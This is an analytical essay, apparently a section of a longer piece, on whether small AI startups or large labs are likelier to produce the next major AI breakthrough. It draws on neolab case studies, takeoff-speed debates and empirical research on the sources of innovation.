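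Nvidia's investment in July 2026 is the best outside evidence that SSI has a promising idea. According to NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker invested after getting rare access to SSI's research, and the deal will increase SSI's compute tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. However, Nvidia probably expects to get much of its money back in chip orders, so it needed less confidence in the research than an ordinary investor would.

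In August, Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said the company would release its first model that month. Commentators, relying only on rumours, guessed that the model could change its own parameters while reading a document. SSI does not seem to have released a model by early December.

### LeCun's model that ignores the leaves

In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. By contrast, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. LeCun argues that an AI needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the AI's own actions would change that.

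Many world models predict video pixel by pixel. Suppose a ball rolls to a fork and is equally likely to go left or right. If training penalises the squared error in each pixel, the best prediction is a half-bright ball on each side, which never happens. A better video generator picks one side and draws the ball there, but it also has to draw every leaf on the trees behind, even though catching the ball doesn't require predicting the leaves.

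In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the next picture instead. One network, the encoder *E*, turns each picture into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor *P*, takes the list for the present picture *x* and an action *a*, and tries to predict the list for the next picture *y*:

error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

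The bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable because the list never has to be turned back into a picture.

The model can also reach zero error without learning anything, if the encoder gives every picture the same list. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse and describes the usual remedy, an extra term in training that pushes the lists to carry as much information as possible.

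A robot can plan with such a model by encoding a picture of the goal, predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the one that ends closest to the goal. *V-JEPA 2-AC*, which Meta built while LeCun still worked there, needs about 16 seconds to choose an action this way, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Planning by generating pixels took about four minutes under comparable conditions. Meta's model also let a robot move objects it had never seen. These results are good evidence for the idea, though 16 seconds per movement is still slow for practical work.

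AMI Labs has shown much less, so the clearest public result for LeCun's approach still comes from one of the world's richest companies. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the choice to predict abstract descriptions but found current models brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, the company's head of world models, said it was still researching and building and would not discuss products.

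### Learning from scratch, and learning after release

Silver wants to do without human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe his planned "superlearner" as an agent that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. They work for Sequoia, one of the investors, which helps explain their enthusiasm. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund has also invested.

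Silver has done this before in a narrow field. In 2017 his team's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games, and after three days it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. But one side always wins at Go, so even two beginners produce a winner to learn from, and most real-life tasks lack this advantage. In a task that needs 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, a beginner who chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts and so almost never gets a reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero avoided this problem because it had already learned enough in pretraining to succeed occasionally.

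A superlearner would therefore need a carefully arranged world in which easy tasks lead to harder ones. Jack Clark recalled that most people were betting on a similar approach in 2017, before pretraining overtook it. The approach may do better now that computers are faster and reinforcement learning has worked well in language models. As far as is publicly known, Ineffable has not yet published a result that would settle whether it does.

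According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, Tworek's company wants learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and network designs that scale better than the transformer. It also plans to automate its own research, so that a small team with AI agents can do what used to take a whole organisation. Axios (2026) describes the company as developing continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release.

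Current models mostly don't do this. They can use a document in their input, but their parameters stay the same, and the document is gone when the conversation ends. Simply continuing to train a model tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets *w* to 1. Training on the new one then moves it to 3, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 4. Real networks have billions of parameters and more room to fit both tasks, but the same thing happens.

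Core Automation has hired people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in August 2026 it was seeking up to $500 million more in funding. Its public record so far is mostly these plans.

Another neolab, Flapping Airplanes, wants models that need far less data. The Decoder reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, and DeepSeek-V3 trained on almost 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the child's efficiency, because the child also learns from sight and touch and ends up knowing much less about specialist subjects. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the company raised $1 billion in the autumn of 2026 without a product.

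### A brain in a basement

The data-efficiency argument is part of a more radical case for outsiders that Steven Byrnes made in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025). Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, runs one fairly simple learning algorithm. People with essentially the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors invented farming, calculus and rockets without anyone to imitate. So an algorithm that can do this exists, and he does not think large language models use it.

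The small size of the human genome supports the use of the word "simple". The genome has about 3 billion letters with 2 bits of information each, or 750 megabytes in total. Most of that has nothing to do with how the brain learns, so evolution cannot have encoded much detailed knowledge in it.

The brain may not need much compute either. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith estimated, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain. Over twenty years, that makes

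10¹⁵ operations per second × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

which is about twice the compute that trained GPT-3 and a fifth of what trained DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's prices, it would cost about $1.2 million. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and at 10¹⁷ operations a second the bill would be $120 million, but any of the four companies except perhaps Core Automation could pay that.

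Most importantly for claim 4, Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes superhuman. Language models were useful early because they imitate text that capable people wrote. A system that has to work everything out for itself lacks that help, so a half-finished one may be no more useful than a toddler. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. A team of 50 would do 30 person-years of work in about seven months, and five person-years in about five weeks.

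The brain shows that a more efficient method is possible, but that is little evidence of how soon anyone will find it. People had always known from birds that flight was possible, but the Wrights still needed a wind tunnel. Nobody has built a system that uses such a method, so the guess of 0 to 30 person-years has no comparable evidence behind it. Every case of AI progress described so far needed much more work after the first impressive result. AlphaGo Zero comes closest to an exception, but it worked in a small domain with a perfect simulator.

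Byrnes is right, though, that experts can overlook an approach while it is still weak. Most vision researchers ignored DanNet, and few physicists noticed Bednorz and Müller's first paper.

### Lumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about a similar scenario in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could take one project far ahead of everyone else, especially once its AI could improve its own design. His main evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The human brain is only three or four times as large and has much the same parts, yet chimpanzees have no science, so a modest change in a brain can apparently change what it can do enormously.

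Hanson accepted that large innovations happen, but he argued that most of the total gain in any field comes from many small ones. A single team could outpace the rest of the world, he argued, only if progress in AI came in much larger steps than progress in other technologies. He also thought that a mind's power comes mainly from how much it knows rather than from its basic design. Knowledge takes many people a long time to gather, and rivals can buy or copy it. At the time he admired Cyc, a project whose staff were entering common-sense knowledge into a computer as millions of separate statements.

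Some of the later evidence supports each man. Language models need a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, and several companies have stayed within months of each other. But the models learned that knowledge from text using one fairly simple design, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Cyc, whose knowledge was entered by hand, never came close to matching them. When AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go in three days, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his view, and Hanson replied that one board game is little evidence about abilities in general.

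Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, made the best-known case for continuous progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that for most inventions, a slightly worse version, such as one that costs more or fails more often, is easier to make than the real thing. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build it first, so the final version will be only a small improvement.

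He uses this to answer the point about chimpanzees. Natural selection did not favor scientific ability for its own sake, so it did not produce slightly worse scientists first. The abilities behind science and culture improved quickly once they began to help people survive. AI companies, by contrast, want useful machines at every stage.

Smooth progress, as Christiano describes it, can still be very fast. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has ever reached.

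Christiano and Yudkowsky later bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In 2021 and 2022, Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. The result supports his view, but only slightly, since both thought it unlikely and fast progress on a test is not the same as one project leaving all the others behind.

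Christiano and Byrnes disagree about whether a crude version of the new method would be useful, or at least visible. Christiano's premise that many people are trying holds for language models. It holds less well for an unfashionable idea that three people are working on, where one group can keep a long lead, as the Wrights did over Europe. But the neolabs are evidence against a small group making a breakthrough unnoticed. Investors gave SSI billions of dollars before it had published anything, and the founders' former employers know that these companies exist. An unknown group would be more likely to be ignored, but it would also have more trouble paying for its experiments.

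### Copy, hire or buy

If one of the four companies finds the missing idea, it will still have to make it work in a large model. The interim International AI Safety Report of 2024 warned that existing infrastructure and developers' habits could delay the use of a new technique at scale. How long this takes depends on the idea. Muon replaced one part of an existing training program, and within a year Moonshot was using it in a model with a trillion parameters. A method that runs badly on today's chips, which are designed around large matrix multiplications, could take many years.

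Delay gives the largest labs time to respond. DeepSeek matched o1 130 days after OpenAI announced it, and a lab with more compute might need less time. SSI's secrecy therefore makes sense, because a rival can't start copying a result it hasn't heard of. A leak would hardly matter if Byrnes's gap takes five weeks to cross, but if it takes seven months, the outsider could lose its lead after a leak in the second month.

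Hiring is another way for ideas to leak. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI. He refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Large companies also buy into the neolabs in advance. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in SSI, according to Globes. Inc. Russia reported in December that Alphabet had also invested in Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other former Google employees founded in August 2026 and which raised $1.2 billion. Inc. Russia also reported that the chip company AMD plans to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, the world-model company of Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet. Even if an outsider has the next great idea, a large company could end up owning it, as happened when Google acquired AlexNet's team.

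The largest labs are also looking for alternatives. In December 2025 Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation. He did not say how much of the innovation half goes on replacing the transformer rather than improving it, and no large lab publishes that figure. Google DeepMind has a substantial programme on world models, including Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move around in. If OpenAI had spent even 5% of its 2024 research compute budget on alternatives, that would have been $250 million, two and a half times what Core Automation raised in its first round.

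Sutskever thinks such comparisons exaggerate the difference. He told Patel that large companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, while SSI can devote nearly all of its compute to one. His point was fair even before Nvidia's investment, but it is weaker against a lab that can afford a side project as large as SSI.

Altman is betting on another architecture as important as the transformer. In the passage that Marcus quotes, Altman advises people to look for a "mega breakthrough", apparently with AI's help, but he did not claim that OpenAI had found one. If AI does much of the searching, whoever has the most capable models and the most chips to run them on may have an advantage.

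Dean and Tworek are betting that a small team with good agents can compete on those terms. Discovery Loop has 43 employees, and Dean says its agents have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improving its models and infrastructure. But nobody has shown that the agents can develop a more powerful generation of AI by themselves.

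## What large studies say about who makes breakthroughs

The cases so far are a biased sample. People remember the Wright brothers partly because two bicycle makers beat the Smithsonian, and a success by a large, well-funded team would have been less memorable. Several researchers have tried to avoid this bias by first collecting inventions, products or papers and then identifying who produced them.

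### Inventors and sellers

In the 1950s many people believed that company laboratories had replaced the individual inventor. The Oxford economist John Jewkes, with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, tested this belief against about sixty important twentieth-century inventions. In his summary, reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education as *The Sources of Invention* (1958), Jewkes credited more than half of them to individuals. For example, two musicians worked out the basis of Kodachrome colour film, and a British watch repairer invented the self-winding wristwatch. Large companies produced others, including nylon (du Pont) and the transistor (Bell Telephone Laboratories).

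Jewkes defined "individual" broadly, including university researchers who were free to choose their own work. Individuals also received more American patents than companies did until the early 1930s, and nearly half of all patents through the 1950s, according to Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*. So their share of the important inventions was about the same as their share of ordinary ones. If they had much less than half of the money, as seems likely, that still implies returns to size below 1 for having ideas.

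Jewkes deliberately left out the later work of turning an invention into a product. Chandy and Tellis (2000) studied that stage in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tracing the main innovations since 1850 in each of 49 kinds of household and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. Three experts rated every innovation from 1 to 9 on how different its technology was and how much more it offered customers. Chandy and Tellis counted an innovation as radical if it averaged at least 5 on both scales, and 53 did. They defined an incumbent as a firm that already sold the previous kind of product.

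| Who first sold the radical product | Before the Second World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 27% | 74% |
| Newcomers | 73% | 26% |
| Large firms (more than 2,500 employees) | 17% | 74% |
| Smaller firms | 83% | 26% |

These percentages imply that the last column covers only 23 products, 17 of them from incumbents. Even so, a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample may be biased, because Chandy and Tellis dropped 29 of their original 93 innovations for lack of reliable information, which is probably hardest to find for small, forgotten firms.

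Large firms never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers, so after the war a large firm was more than a thousand times as likely as a smaller one to be first with a radical product. How this compares with its resources depends on how much bigger it was. If the average large firm was 1,000 times the size of the average smaller one, the power *r* in the model of 64 groups would be about 1. If it was 200 times the size, *r* would be about 1.3. The calculation is very rough because most manufacturers never tried to make a watch or a photocopier, and some of the innovators were not American.

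The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Jewkes credits the two musicians with Kodachrome, while Chandy and Tellis's rule would credit Kodak, which sold it. Individuals could have kept coming up with many of the ideas while large firms became the ones that usually brought them to market. The same division of labour occurred with fission and, to some extent, with AlexNet.

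Chandy and Tellis suggest that large firms improved after 1945 partly because many of them split into self-governing divisions. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko sold the first quartz watch in 1969, after two of its divisions, each with its own research, design and factories, had competed with each other. A company organised this way can make two attempts at a problem instead of one large one. More recent research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, also finds that established firms are more likely than smaller ones to pursue new technological opportunities and to succeed.

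In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished innovations that build on incumbents' existing skills from those that make those skills useless. They expected incumbents to introduce the first kind and newcomers the second. The histories of airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers supported them, but the test was limited. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* notes that the airlines had no skill-destroying innovations, and Chandy and Tellis object that studies of this kind chose their industries for convenience. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a later comparison of two changes in cancer drug research, adds that it matters whether incumbents can gain access to the new skills.

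Both points fit AI quite well. AlexNet made years of expertise in hand-designed image features nearly useless, and newcomers to the contest built it. Building the transformer took skills that Google already had. Google also acquired the skills behind AlexNet within months by buying its inventors' company. So a successor to the transformer that still learns from text on large clusters of GPUs would favour the largest labs, while one that made their data and training software irrelevant would favour them less, at least until they hired its inventors.

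### An index of disruption

Science has no sales figures, so researchers usually judge papers by who cites them. A plain count of citations can't tell a paper that starts a new line of work from one that improves an old line. The disruption index tries to separate the two. For a given paper, it sorts the later papers into three groups:

- *i* of them cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list
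- *j* of them cite both the paper and at least one of those works
- *k* of them cite at least one of those works but not the paper

disruption = (*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If *i* is 6, *j* is 2 and *k* is 2, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. It is 1 when every later paper in the three groups cites the paper but none of its predecessors, and −1 when every one cites both the paper and at least one predecessor.

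Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019). They reported that small teams tended to disrupt, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. James Evans told Physics World that small teams can't compete with larger ones at building on earlier work, so they have more to gain and less to lose from trying something else. He also thinks disagreements in large teams push members towards whatever they have in common.

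The index has serious faults. If the paper that scored 0.4 also cited one famous work, which 990 other papers cite without citing the paper itself, *k* would rise to 992 and the index would fall to 0.004, although the paper's contents and influence would be the same. Alexander Petersen and colleagues showed that the index therefore falls as reference lists get longer, for reasons that have nothing to do with innovation. When they allowed for this, the link between small teams and disruption was very weak, and it reversed among teams of eight or more. The index also fails when a database is missing a paper's reference list, because *j* and *k* are then both zero and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of a widely reported decline in disruptive science to records like these.

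Even a perfect index would provide little evidence about claim 4, because a small team can work for a very large organisation. Eight people at Google wrote the transformer paper, and two at IBM found the first copper oxide superconductor. Large labs could therefore also use evidence that small teams disrupt when deciding how to organise themselves.

### Universities and companies in AI

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), Liang, Zhuang and colleagues compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether the authors worked at universities, companies or both. They measured each paper's citations, disruption and novelty, with novelty based on how unusual a combination of sources the paper cited. One paper that scored as highly novel applied a branch of statistics to uncertain labels on chest X-rays.

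| Measure | University teams compared with company teams |
|---|---|
| Being among the 10% most cited (papers of 2015) | Companies 74% more likely |
| Average disruption index | Companies 42% higher |
| Median novelty (papers of 2020) | Universities 2.8 times as high |
| Leading models produced in 2022 | Companies 25, universities 2 |

Company papers tended to have more experienced authors, which might explain part of their lead in citations. When Liang and colleagues allowed for team size, seniority and field, that lead shrank by about 30% and the universities' lead in novelty by about 20%. Mixed teams resembled company teams when their first and last authors came from companies, and were more like university teams when those authors came from universities, so they did not combine the two strengths.

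The first two rows give rates per paper, but universities publish most papers. If universities published six times as many papers as companies, they would still produce more than three times as many of the most cited ones. The last row is probably biased toward companies. To be listed, a model had to have at least 1,000 citations and be used in large projects, and a company with products can arrange that use much more easily.

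In many fields, novel papers eventually attract at least as many citations as conventional ones. In AI they did not, even after several years. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI moves so fast that a paper nobody notices early is soon out of date. Another possible explanation is that most unusual combinations of ideas are not very useful. The transformer shows how universities and companies can both matter. Attention came from universities in Bremen and Montreal, and Google built the version now in wide use.

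### Who invented the parts of a language model

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a study for Epoch AI, traced where the methods in the ten largest language models with public documentation came from. It found 26 innovations with at least one company behind them. Google originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. DeepMind, counted separately from the rest of Google, had a part in three more. Google and DeepMind together were therefore involved in 17 of the 26, or 65%, which is a large share but well below the 90% of underlying breakthroughs that Hassabis claims for Google's groups. Their share of all the innovations was lower still, because the list leaves out those that came only from universities, such as the optimizer Adam.

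A company's size was a poor guide to how much it contributed. The same study's database held about 10,100 AI papers from Google and 163 from OpenAI. Google had 62 times as many papers but only 2.8 times as many innovations, which would mean that innovations grew as roughly the 0.25 power of the number of papers. Comparing Google with Meta, which had 3,300 papers, gives a power of about 1.4. Papers are a crude measure of resources, particularly for OpenAI, which published little and spent heavily on compute. But such different estimates suggest that something other than size, perhaps what each company chose to work on, explains much of the difference.

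*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides a newer list of 36 pretraining methods, drawn from the documentation of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It also reports the total compute used for all the experiments in the papers that introduced them. Twenty-nine of the methods came from companies and seven from universities.

About half of the methods needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, the amount used for a NanoGPT speedrun entry. A similar share needed no more compute than training GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, mainly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be checked without training a whole model. A lack of chips therefore can't be the only reason universities contributed so few. Companies wrote nine of the 14 papers that report using hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Companies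 also had more engineers, and they learn which problems are worth solving by running huge models every day.

The cost has risen quickly, though. Barnett estimates that, excluding methods that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 each took at least 1,600 times as much. One of them, training a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one, took more compute to test than GPT-3 took to train.

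Barnett warns that these figures leave out experiments that failed or were never published. One speedrun contestant tried about 30 ideas before one worked, and if that rate were typical, an innovation would take many times more computing power than the published figure. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their use, so some of these discoveries could have been made with less. The figures also leave out the earlier research an innovation built on and the later work to confirm that it helps in larger models.

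Both lists are missing work that companies kept secret. Cottier and colleagues had to exclude GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because their developers had said too little about them, and Barnett could use only open models. Methods that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google found and didn't publish are left out, and if a university finds the same method, it gets the credit. The lists therefore probably understate the largest labs' share, and by more each year as those labs publish less.

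Secrecy can also hide the contributions of outsiders, since nobody can tell when a closed lab has adopted a university's idea. Developers also tend to use and cite their own work. Four of the ten models in the 2023 study came from Google or DeepMind, and DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in its model. On balance, the leading labs' share of everything they now use is probably larger than the 29 in 36 found for companies as a whole, but nobody outside those labs can check.

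### Seven million papers

Lu and colleagues argue that the supply of new innovations is changing, which can't be seen by counting past ones. In October 2026 they published an analysis of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They concluded that each AI breakthrough attracts so many researchers that it uses up the variety the next one has to come from.

Their first result is that attention in computer science has become more concentrated since 2017. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated the Gini coefficient of the keywords' popularity in each year. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. For example, four keywords that appear in 1, 1, 1 and 7 papers have a coefficient of 0.45. In computer science, it stayed around 0.26 through the arrival of the Web, the smartphone and AlexNet,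 then rose to 0.33 within eight years of the transformer's introduction in 2017. Citations became more concentrated too, and AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas, treating every noun in a title or abstract as one. A noun is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is born when it first becomes stable and dies after three years without being stable, though it can come back. The share of newborn ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, declining after each jump.

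They also counted the live ideas in each year and fitted an S-shaped curve to each period, like those ecologists use for a population that grows until it runs out of food. After each breakthrough, the number of live ideas rose towards a new, higher ceiling and then dropped below the curve. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. In the period of large language models, the number began to bend downwards before reaching its ceiling.

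Structural biology showed a similar pattern. One burst of new nouns came when electron microscopes became sharp enough to show nearly every atom in a protein, and a smaller one came after AlphaFold. AlphaFold seems to have revived old ideas more than it created new ones, because it solved structures that researchers had given up on. The first burst came from academic instrument builders, so the pattern does not depend on companies setting the agenda.

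### Is a noun an idea?

The method's most obvious weakness is how it defines an idea. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before 2017, so it may not count the two most important ideas of the period as new. It would count "BERT" and the name of any program that ten papers mention two years in a row. Lu and colleagues got the same results using phrases instead of single nouns. Phrases can capture new combinations of old words, but some phrases are also just names.

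The threshold of ten papers causes a different problem, because the total number of papers changes from year to year. A term that appears in one paper out of 20,000 will be in five papers in a year with 100,000 papers, and in 25 in a year with 500,000. It then counts as a "new idea" even though its share of papers is the same. A term can also drop below the threshold because the database is missing papers. Lu and colleagues used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and Cottier and colleagues had found in 2023 that it had fewer publications for 2021 and 2022 because one of its sources had closed. If the gap has not been filled since, some ideas will seem to have died when only their records were missing.

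The latest figures are especially doubtful because of the rule about the following year. The data end in December 2025, so there are no 2026 papers to confirm the nouns of 2025, and only an incomplete set of 2025 papers to confirm those of 2024. The apparent downturn in the large language model period falls in exactly these years. Lu and colleagues say this part of their result needs more data.

Each curve also has six adjustable numbers, while the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six yearly points. A curve that flexible can fit almost any series of that length, so its ceiling means little. Only two periods have finished, so the claim that stronger breakthroughs fade faster is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

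Two results from Lu and colleagues about researchers who change field are weaker than they sound. They found 918,862 such moves, 54% of them into AI. The other 46% could all have been moves out of AI, so the net gain could be as small as 8% of all moves, or about 70,000. They also describe the people most likely to move as mid-career, but the likelihood peaks at an "age" of 31.8, and they define age as years since a researcher's first publication. Most researchers are near the end of their careers by then.

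*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrowing independently by comparing the full texts of random pairs of papers from the same year. In computer science, the pairs became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while mathematics and physics hardly changed. But variety in computer science fell at an almost steady rate, starting before the transformer and slowing slightly after 2021, which doesn't fit the idea that each breakthrough narrows the field more sharply than the last. Some of the similarity may also come from format, since computer scientists increasingly use the same section headings. So computer science has probably narrowed, but the evidence that it is running out of ideas is weak.

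### Fewer tries than researchers

Narrowing matters even if the supply of ideas is unlimited, because it makes the tries less independent. Suppose that 100 groups each have a 1% chance of making some breakthrough this year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that they form ten clusters of ten, and that the groups in a cluster are so alike that they all succeed or all fail. There are then only ten separate tries, and the chance falls to

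1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

The average number of groups that succeed is one in both cases, but with clusters, usually none succeed and occasionally ten do at once. A crowded field should therefore have more simultaneous discoveries and also more long delays in which everyone overlooks the same thing. In AI, for example, two labs announced proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and developers shared a mistake about the size of their models for two years.

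The same reasoning applies inside a large lab. In the imaginary field of 64 groups, the largest lab has 50 times the resources of a small group, enough for perhaps 50 projects to the small group's one. If the projects are all different, the lab has 50 times the small group's chance, and the power is 1. If every five projects are variations on one idea, the lab has only ten separate tries and ten times the chance, so the power is about 0.59. Hattori-Seiko avoided some of this loss by letting two divisions compete.

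Small groups have an advantage only if they pursue enough different ideas. If all sixty follow the fashion and pursue only six ideas between them, they have six tries, fewer than the largest lab has alone. Most computer scientists work outside the largest labs, so the narrowing that Lu and colleagues measured has largely occurred among the groups that could surprise those labs. Evans, who worked on both that study and the one about team size, said in the UChicago News article *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". By this arithmetic, it matters more that the efforts are disconnected than that they are small.

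Crowding has benefits too. Dozens of groups repeated the work on copper oxides in 1987 and raised the record temperature within a year. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be an efficient way to develop an existing paradigm, but they worry that too little will be left for its successor.

### What this implies about returns to size

None of these studies measures the power *r* directly, because they count successes and have little information on people who tried and failed, but they make some values more plausible than others. The power is probably below 1 for having an idea that someone can test cheaply, since individuals produced more than half of the inventions Jewkes studied, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed only modest hardware. It seems to have been 1 or more since 1945 for being first to sell a radical product.

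For new training methods, the power has probably been rising. If the compute behind an innovation grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, the cost roughly doubles annually. A group that could just afford a typical set of experiments five years ago could now pay for less than a twentieth of one on the same budget. This favours the largest labs as a group, though not any single one of them, especially for ideas whose benefits appear only at scale. Outsiders have their best chance with ideas that a small experiment can test and that few others are pursuing. DanNet, AlexNet and Muon were ideas of this kind.
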